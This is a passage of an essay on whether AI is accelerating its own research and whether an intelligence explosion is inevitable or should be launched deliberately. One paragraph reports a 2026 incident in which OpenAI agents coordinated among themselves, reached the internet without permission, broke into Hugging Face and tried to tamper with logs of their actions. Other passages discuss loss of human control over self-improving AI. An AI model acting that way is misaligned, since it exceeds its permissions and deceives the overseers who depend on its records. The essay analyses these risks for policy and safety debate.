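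Tests with a fixed goal avoid this problem, but their results depend heavily on how much other people have already improved the starting point. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. METR's NanoGPT test started the agents from code that volunteers had spent almost two years improving, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to around two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained only about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

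Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged which choice was better. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly, so these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than their users overall. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

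The most impressive result concerns how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

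Agents have been less impressive at finding original ideas. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress in the NanoGPT test, and that their apparent gains were random noise. The project's maintainer estimated that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but many weren't very original.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and asked those researchers to judge the agents' papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers, and a repeat with a different model failed in much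 the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers may have judged a machine's attempt at their own question harshly. Still, they had far more expertise in the subject than an automated benchmark grader could apply.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data from everyday work inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of task that the company's agents could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than it would have on METR's benchmark trend. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and the CRUX results fit that explanation.

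None of this rules out a large speed-up. An agent that can't finish a research project alone may still save a researcher weeks on each one. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly used Claude as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The failures matter more for what happens next. While people have to supply the ideas, their work limits the speed-up, like the ten days that AI can't shorten in Thorstad's hundred-day project, and Leitl's runaway loop with people trapped outside it is still some way off.

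### How much faster the models improve

METR has the best evidence on this, because Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed employees and analysed unpublished data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

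The main measurement of this speed-up uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses make the result look less firm. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and only 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

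METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace had exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. So employees who felt 12 times as productive worked for a company whose models were improving twice as fast. Part of the difference must be exaggeration, but some real productivity gains also don't make models improve faster. Anthropic had already found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and writing a training program faster doesn't shorten the training run.

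Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He said that describing what drove the speed-up might give other developers a road map.

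METR seems to have been willing to contradict its host. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

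### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss on a single piece is zero if the model was certain of the correct piece, and the natural logarithm of two, or about 0.69, if it gave that piece a probability of one half. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many pieces.

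OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026, gives the loss of successive models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These figures mean that the models typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki argues that most of the models' new abilities came with these seemingly small improvements, and that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

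*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction usually takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

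AI doing AI research could produce such a change, but so could several other things. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only "in a smaller part" to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests how this could have happened (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, and in about March 2026 it released one model that contained the results of two years of ordinary human research. By then it also had far more computing power than it had used for earlier models, so it could train several larger ones in quick succession. The commenter doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that anyone who prefers another explanation should first show that this one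 is inadequate. That seems right, especially as this explanation agrees with OpenAI's own account.

The sevenfold ratio also depends on a very slow starting pace. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. If years of research reached the models all at once, averaging over the whole period makes more sense. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which is about twice the slow pace and less than a third of the fast one.

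Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. Models read text in chunks, and OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary of chunks with GPT-4o. The longer chunks this allows are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the newer models would look worse than they were and the slow period would look slower. Toby Ord has also worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

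Even a perfectly accurate loss curve would cover only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write working code, and none of that appears in the pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's models therefore improved a great deal while their loss hardly changed, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't imply a sevenfold acceleration in ability.

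*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

### A single gain or a continuing acceleration?

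After a one-time gain, progress might jump and then continue at its old pace, or it might settle at a faster pace. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising because each generation of models would speed up work on the next. The pace would also have to rise without faster growth in staff or chips, since a company can always speed up for a while by spending more.

The data from Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the unreleased models in METR's report rule this out because they continued the faster trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This evidence favours a lasting change of pace over a single jump, at least at Anthropic.

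The evidence doesn't yet show that the pace keeps rising. METR compared two periods at Anthropic, and Cotra and colleagues fitted OpenAI's losses with a single change of slope, so neither analysis could detect a second acceleration after the first. If Anthropic's pace had climbed steadily from its old level, an average of 1.9 times that level over the year would mean it had reached about 2.8 times by the end. METR's estimate for October 2026 is closer to 2. But the true figure could be as high as 3, and the estimate and the average come largely from the same scores, so this is only weak evidence that the pace has levelled off.

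The next year of data should be more informative. Suppose Anthropic's pace really did double between October 2025 and October 2026. The table shows later progress, as a multiple of the old pace, if the pace then stayed constant, kept doubling every year, or followed the growth equation with a singularity.

| What happens to the pace | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at its new level | 2 | 2 |
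| It doubles every year | 2.8 | 4 |
| It follows the equation with a singularity | 4 | infinite |

The last row is an extreme case, because the equation assumes that AI already does all the research. With a margin of error as wide as METR's, a measurement in April could barely distinguish the first two rows, but a measurement in October probably could. Such measurements would be more convincing if the companies also reported how fast their staff and computing power for experiments had grown, because training compute is only part of what research uses.

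By early December 2026 nobody had published data showing a second acceleration of this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues had judged the feedback too weak to sustain one. But a self-sustaining process could look like this in its first year. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. It had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the eleven weeks.

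## Will someone cause an intelligence explosion sooner or later, whatever others do?

Even if AI research can speed itself up enough to cause an intelligence explosion, someone still has to build the systems that do it, and people could in principle decide not to. A common reply is that it makes no difference what any one person, company or country decides, because somebody else will go ahead.

### Three versions of the claim

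Vernor Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity*, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought that even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage. A country that forbade these advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also thought that safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able, so competition would favour machines without them.

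Vinge's "if" is a real condition, since he allowed that a Singularity might be impossible, for instance if people never managed to automate the design work needed for better hardware. He also thought that people, as "the initiators", could influence how it began, though he wasn't sure how best to do so.

Lee Corbin wrote in 2002 that "someone somewhere will do this". He feared that the first group to succeed would have saved time by leaving out the "touchy-feely stuff" that might save his life.

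Ames (2002) thought a ban wouldn't work because millions of computers could run the dangerous experiments. He expected the bad guys to go ahead if the good guys held back. He considered giving up AI equivalent to suicide and said he wasn't going to stop trying.

Vinge argues that a ban would fail because governments wouldn't want to keep to it, and Ames argues that they couldn't enforce it. These are separate reasons, so evidence against one doesn't count against the other.

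### Leitl's answer

Leitl denied that someone was certain to cause an intelligence explosion during the vulnerability window, and argued that people could intervene. Authorities could close off the easy routes, and the hard ones needed so many resources that a project was unlikely to succeed while it stayed secret. He doubted that the successful group would be very small. The easiest route he could see was to let programs evolve in competition with one another on a vast amount of molecular hardware, which nobody had.

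Five days later another member, Rafal Smigrodzki, objected that some autocratic states could hide even a nuclear weapons programme, and that nobody would notice a bunch of geeks with workstations. Leitl wasn't interested in them, because he thought they would get nowhere. Smigrodzki then asked why Leitl was so outraged by Yudkowsky's project if such attempts were hopeless. Leitl admitted that he couldn't think of any current attempt that was a threat. He worried that the ideas might motivate people with a better chance of succeeding, and he thought that arguing against those ideas was worth the time.

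He also told Yudkowsky that whether to build a critical AI was a "purely personal choice", and that enforcing a ban on everyone else was a separate issue. Yudkowsky answered that enforcement was the crux. He thought that trying to slow things down would hold back universities and nonprofits before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states.

Yudkowsky also objected that the window might be hard to close, and Leitl doesn't seem to have answered him. Leitl was relying on uploading, and Yudkowsky asked how there could be enough computing power to upload millions of people without anybody using some spare machines in a basement to build an AI. If Yudkowsky was right, the danger would grow as long as the window stayed open.

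### A yearly chance

Suppose that each year, if no one has yet caused an intelligence explosion, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will. The chance of getting through twenty years without one is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of an explosion within twenty years is 64 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the twenty-year chance is 18 per cent.

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 60 years |
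|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured the rate, so these figures are only illustrative. Corbin's claim is nearly true in the bottom row and clearly false in the top left corner. Policy can change both the rate and the length of the window. Halving both, from 5 per cent a year over twenty years to 2.5 per cent a year over ten, reduces the total probability from 64 to 22 per cent.

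The rate may change over time. If it starts at 1 per cent and doubles every five years as computers get cheaper, the chance over twenty years is 54 per cent, compared with 18 per cent at a constant rate. This is Yudkowsky's objection: a policy has to get stricter over time just to keep the danger from rising. The rate could also fall, for example if a ban became better established. If it starts at 5 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total chance never gets above about 40 per cent, even over unlimited time.

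All these figures assume an explosion is possible. If there is only an even chance that the feedback can run away, the 64 per cent falls to 32 per cent.

Hal Finney wrote in the same thread that AI presumably couldn't stay out of reach forever. He was right, but Leitl only needed a runaway AI to stay out of reach until people were less vulnerable.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as infinitely strong. They assume that a regulation is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project, and that a delay doesn't count unless it lasts for ever. In the example above, a regulation that cut the yearly chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would let some projects through, but it would still reduce the twenty-year risk from 64 per cent to 18 per cent.

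### Does competition force anyone to build?

Vinge's argument depends on what the competitors expect to win. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to spend one unit of wealth on weapons. If only one player builds weapons, that player takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice, because it gains nine units if the other player doesn't build and limits the loss to one unit instead of ten if the other does. This is an arms race that works as Vinge described.

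Now suppose that if either player builds, both lose ten units, and a builder also loses the unit spent on building. Nobody who understands this game has a reason to build, even if the other player is building. Grace calls it a suicide race. If the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

With these payoffs, building is better whatever the other player does if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and never better if it is above 90 per cent. Grace reports that the median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But Grace made up the payoffs, and they count extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, building is always better only below about 8 per cent. Between about 8 and 90 per cent, each player should build only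 if the other does.

So competition can make people build something they would all prefer not to exist, but only if they think the danger is small or expect their rivals to build it anyway. If governments were really in deadly fear of the result, as Vinge imagined, they would face different incentives from the ones he described and would have a strong reason to seek an agreement.

### Technologies that people held back

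Grace also argues that people hold back valuable technologies quite often. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though countries never explicitly agreed to avoid them. Chinese authorities imprisoned a person who had edited the genes of babies.

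Cloning is a weaker precedent than it seems. A country that cloned its best engineers would have to wait about twenty years for the clones to grow up, so its rivals would have little reason to hurry. But a company can start earning money from a better AI model within weeks.

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which the temptation was larger. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger:

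- Cooling the planet by geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented the research.
- Safety regulation in the United States has made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

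These cases make it hard to argue that people always take up a technology if it is valuable enough. But it isn't clear that any person or company stood to make trillions of dollars. Most of the benefit would have gone to the public, and a drug company couldn't have charged for all the lives that an earlier vaccine saved. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason for doubt about these cases, and expects the makers of AI to keep more of the value they create.

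AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples of people who gave up something valuable because of harm that wouldn't directly affect them. A runaway AI would endanger its makers too, which should make restraint easier than in these cases, provided the makers believe they are in danger.

Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Maas thinks people underestimate how common such decisions are because they remember existing weapons far better than abandoned ones. When people do remember an abandoned project, they often assume it could never have worked.

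However, many of the abandoned projects ended because of cost or political infighting, and only a few because of concern about the risks. Maas also finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop without producing anything profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

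Restraint can also be fragile. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Restraint may also need to be more complete for AI than for other technologies. Limiting the number of nuclear power plants limits the harm, because two plants produce about twice as much waste as one. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a ban that stopped nine projects out of ten might only postpone the disaster.

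### A large project that stayed hidden

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, just before signing. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, at least seven or eight of which could begin producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

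This is very close to what Vinge predicted, since one side gave up the technology and the other went ahead. It is also a serious problem for Leitl's claim that large projects can't stay secret. Chas (2022) notes that details of the programme's full extent emerged only after defections. The first defector Leitenberg mentions, the director of a major facility, reached Britain in October 1989, almost eighteen years after the expansion began. Even after that, the work continued, although American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991.

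But the treaty was unusually easy to break, because the United States and the Soviet Union had removed the on-site inspections and the ban on research from Britain's draft. The case therefore shows that a state can hide a huge programme when a treaty has no inspectors, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty that has them. Soviet intelligence also never found an offensive programme in the United States after 1971, because the Americans had actually stopped, so the treaty's failure in the Soviet Union didn't make restraint impossible in the United States.

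### Millions of computers, or a few companies?

Ames relied on the number of computers in the world. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an explosion in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be 63 per cent. But if setting one off takes far more computing power than any of them owns, each person's chance is zero, and so is their combined chance.

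So far the second case has been much closer to the truth. In Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company concluded around 2017 that progress came mainly from more computing power. It then sought far more than it had planned to use, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. In his experience, even new algorithms tend to come from people with access to a lot of computing power. OpenAI planned to run its automated research intern on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. That many chips need buildings, electricity and suppliers, so they are harder to hide than one workstation among millions.

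This makes a ban easier to enforce than Ames thought, though not easy. AI Impacts points out that inspectors can tell fairly early when someone is building a nuclear power plant, but might struggle to distinguish a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

The advantage also shrinks over time. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. If the same happened to a system that needs 100,000 chips today, it would need about 140 seven years from now, even if the chips got no better. Ames's objection would then begin to apply again. Until then, the companies with the most computing power would probably reach any threshold long before hobbyists, so in practice "someone somewhere" now means one of a few well-known companies.

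Each of these companies can still believe that its own decision hardly matters. If five companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance per year of starting an explosion, the chance that at least one did so within five years would be 93 per cent. If one company withdrew, that chance would fall only to 88 per cent. But if all five withdrew, or a government stopped them, the risk from these companies would fall to zero.

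### Does "naturally" still describe it?

Vinge imagined a Singularity that was natural in Leitl's sense. He thought the event that set it off would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". By 2026 the largest companies were announcing target dates. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that OpenAI planned to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards the second. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that many other AI companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement.

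Pachocki uses almost the same word as Leitl when he calls AI's growing role in its own development "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress". But he also says that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement. It could make its models better at mathematics, he explains, but gives this a lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. OpenAI is therefore choosing self-improvement over another kind of progress, not producing it as a by-product.

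Pachocki's reason is that OpenAI would otherwise fall behind, which isn't quite what Leitl objected to when he asked Yudkowsky not to precipitate a Singularity "just because we can". Competition was supposed to cause a Singularity naturally, without deliberate action, but it is now why companies act deliberately.

The companies are also aiming for something narrower than an explosion. OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and Pachocki wants people to remain part of the improvement process. Kahn quotes the company admitting that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). So if an explosion came, the companies would have created the feedback loop deliberately but might have lost control of it by accident.

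None of this makes an explosion inevitable. If nobody objects, it seems likely that some company will automate most of AI research, because several are trying, they have the money, and AI already does much of the work. Whether that would cause an explosion is less certain, since it depends on returns to research that nobody has measured well. Calling an explosion inevitable also implies that it would happen even if people did object, and there is little support for that in the history of other technologies. Pachocki describes self-improvement as where the current path leads, but he doesn't claim that it would happen despite objections. He asks for a "conscious choice" about how to proceed and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

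Believing that an intelligence explosion is inevitable can affect how fast people move towards one. Maas mentions that for centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A company that believes its rivals will automate AI research whatever it does has a reason to hurry, and its hurry gives the rivals the same reason. Leitl had no project to fear in 2002, but he was probably right to take the idea seriously.

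## Why might it be wrong to bring one about on purpose?

A company that thinks an explosion is inevitable can easily conclude that it does no extra harm by starting one first. Leitl rejected this excuse in 2002. He never set out his whole argument in one place, but his messages contain these steps:

1. Nobody knows whether a hard-edged Singularity would happen anyway.
2. During the vulnerability window it would probably kill everyone, and nobody could undo it.
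3. No human being's judgement is good enough for a decision of that size.
4. Anyone able to build a runaway AI is free not to build it.
5. So nobody should start a Singularity merely because they can.

It is easy to accept Leitl's conclusion that being able to cause a Singularity doesn't mean anyone should. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes John von Neumann making the same point in 1955, that what people could do is "no index to what should be done". But Yudkowsky had a better reason to cause one, because he believed that humanity would either have a successful Singularity or die out. Leitl's argument counts against him only if that reason was too weak to justify the danger.

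When Yudkowsky wrote as though he had no alternative, Leitl told him that this was only a belief. Leitl was right, since nobody was forcing Yudkowsky to build anything, so Yudkowsky can't use necessity as an excuse. But his freedom not to build doesn't show that refraining is better, just as a surgeon's freedom not to operate doesn't show that the patient is better off without surgery.

### If no explosion was coming

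Someone who causes a singularity on purpose is responsible for more or less of the danger depending on what would have happened otherwise. If one would have happened anyway, it doesn't matter to that responsibility whether ordinary research or a rival project would have caused it.

| | An explosion was coming anyway | No explosion was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | It happens sooner and in different hands. The launcher answers for the difference. | It happens only because of the launch. The launcher creates the whole of the risk. |
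| Refrain | It happens later, through someone else's work. | It doesn't happen. |

Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, however it starts. If one was coming anyway, starting it on purpose leaves the risk at 40 per cent. If none was coming, starting one raises the risk from zero to 40 per cent. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should therefore put the risk at 40 per cent if somebody starts an explosion on purpose and 20 per cent if nobody does.

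So Leitl didn't have to show that a Singularity was unlikely. Any real doubt about whether one was coming makes launching the more dangerous choice, unless a deliberate launch would be safer than the explosion it replaced, as Yudkowsky thought. But "we don't know" is a weak argument against launching if the doubt is small. If an explosion were 99 per cent certain, launching would raise the risk only from 39.6 to 40 per cent. Leitl declined to give a probability, so he could argue that a launch adds some risk but couldn't say how much. Yudkowsky had good reason to insist that a Singularity would occur naturally, because then the right-hand column of the table no longer matters.

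### Does waiting keep options open?

Leitl also assumed, mostly without saying so, that a team that holds back this year can still launch next year but can't undo a launch. Suppose that a design has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if launched, and that ten more years of research would reveal whether it would. Waiting, and then launching only if the design turns out to be safe, removes that risk but means ten years' delay and whatever else goes wrong in the meantime.

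Waiting is worth much less if nobody can learn whether a design is safe without running it, or if someone else is likely to launch first. Leitl had no end date in mind, but expected people to block the dangerous routes until they felt safe. By then, Leitl thought, they would have moved to faster hardware and could deal with a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players".

Leitl thought a launch would also close off later options. If the AI became a singleton, a single power with final control over the world, it would be "an infinitely narrow bottleneck" that removed a lot of choice from the world. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI didn't have to be a singleton. He also thought he would have more choices inside a Friendly singleton than he had in 2002, when society and physics limited him. Perhaps he would, but people under such a power might be able to do almost anything except decide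 to live without it, and Leitl cared about that choice.

### How dangerous does it have to be?

Leitl's descriptions of the danger varied. In one message on 8 June, he first called runaway experiments "potentially lethal" and then said a successful one would very probably devastate the Earth. The next day he treated the end of all local life as the default result. He reasoned that a seed AI would grow through "giant, yet uncharted expanses of complexity", so no human could predict its course, let alone constrain it.

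Yudkowsky denied that disaster was the default outcome for someone smart enough to build a seed AI, and said he had never claimed he could constrain the unknowable. Neither man had direct evidence, because nobody had built one.

Yudkowsky later came to hold a view close to Leitl's premise. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, according to the summary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Other experts are less certain, and many put the chance that AI causes extinction at around 10 per cent. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none, a conclusion quoted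 in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

A 10 per cent chance is far below "probably", but it may be enough for Leitl's purposes. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Almost anyone would refuse. A powerful AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it would put eight billion lives at risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

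Häggström admits that a risk below some limit is too small to worry about. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 per cent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to state his own, but thinks the current risk is far above it. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

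He also warns against applying the limit to one project at a time. If 35 projects each take a separate 2 per cent risk, each stays within Aaronson's limit, but humanity has only a 49 per cent chance of surviving them all.

An explosion could also do great harm without killing everyone, merely by being fast. Chan and colleagues expect three main harms from the speed itself:

- Dangers could arrive faster than society can steer away from them or adapt. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.
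- People could lose control of AI. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A flawed system could then pass its flaws on to its successors.
- Checks on power could fail, because they work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that.

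A 2026 incident makes the loss of control easier to imagine. OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

Chan and colleagues call all three harms uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few subjects long before the rest, which would give people more time, and it might also speed up safety research. Still, someone who finds extinction far-fetched could object to a deliberate launch because of these harms. The harms would be just as bad if the explosion started by accident, so they count against a deliberate launch only to the extent that it makes an explosion more likely, earlier or faster.

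### A decision too large for anyone

Leitl told Yudkowsky that as a human being he was "too limited to allow decisions on this scale", and that he trusted nobody else's judgement either. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was why a Friendly AI had to be more than a stand-in for its programmers. He also said that human-level minds shouldn't choose a future under a singleton. Leitl answered that building something to make a decision is also making a decision.

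Leitl seems right about this, because someone would still have to judge that the AI was fit to decide, and a mistake there could be as permanent as any other. But his premise also applies to his own proposal. If Yudkowsky was right that people would die out without a Singularity, holding back was also a decision about humanity's entire future. Bad judgement is a reason to prefer a choice that people can correct later, which favours waiting only if they could still change course afterwards.

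A decision this large also raises the question of who is entitled to make it. Leitl objected that a very small group would settle everybody's future. Yudkowsky replied that even a two-thirds majority of every sentient being on Earth could make moral errors, or have no right to impose its view on the rest. He hoped to avoid the problem by giving the builders no special position. He said the AI would learn how people arrive at moral opinions rather than copy its programmers' opinions, and would keep nothing peculiar to the programmers. If Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, a Friendly AI would have no reason to listen to Yudkowsky over him, whoever had built it.

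Majorities make moral errors, but so do small groups, and Leitl thought a consensus among people had the advantage that none of them was omnipotent. Yudkowsky's answer also works only if the project succeeds. A Friendly AI might treat its builders and everyone else alike, but if the builders made a mistake, billions of people would die from a risk that only the builders had chosen to take.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of overlooking the importance of politics in making AI safe. He quoted its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

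### Ten careful builders

A group may be too ready to launch even if everybody in it is careful and unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each carry out the same project alone. Each estimates whether it would do more good than harm, with some random error, and goes ahead if the answer is good. If the project is in fact harmful and each of N people has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

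1 − (1 − p)^N

If any one of ten people could cause a singularity alone, the most optimistic of them would decide for everybody. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to cause one, the chance that at least one of them would make that mistake is about 40 per cent.

The formula assumes that people make errors independently. AI companies hire from the same universities and their researchers read the same papers, so their errors probably overlap. If all ten always made the same mistake together, the chance of a mistaken launch would be only 5 per cent. But the formula leaves out self-interest, and a company that expects to profit from a launch is more likely to misjudge it.

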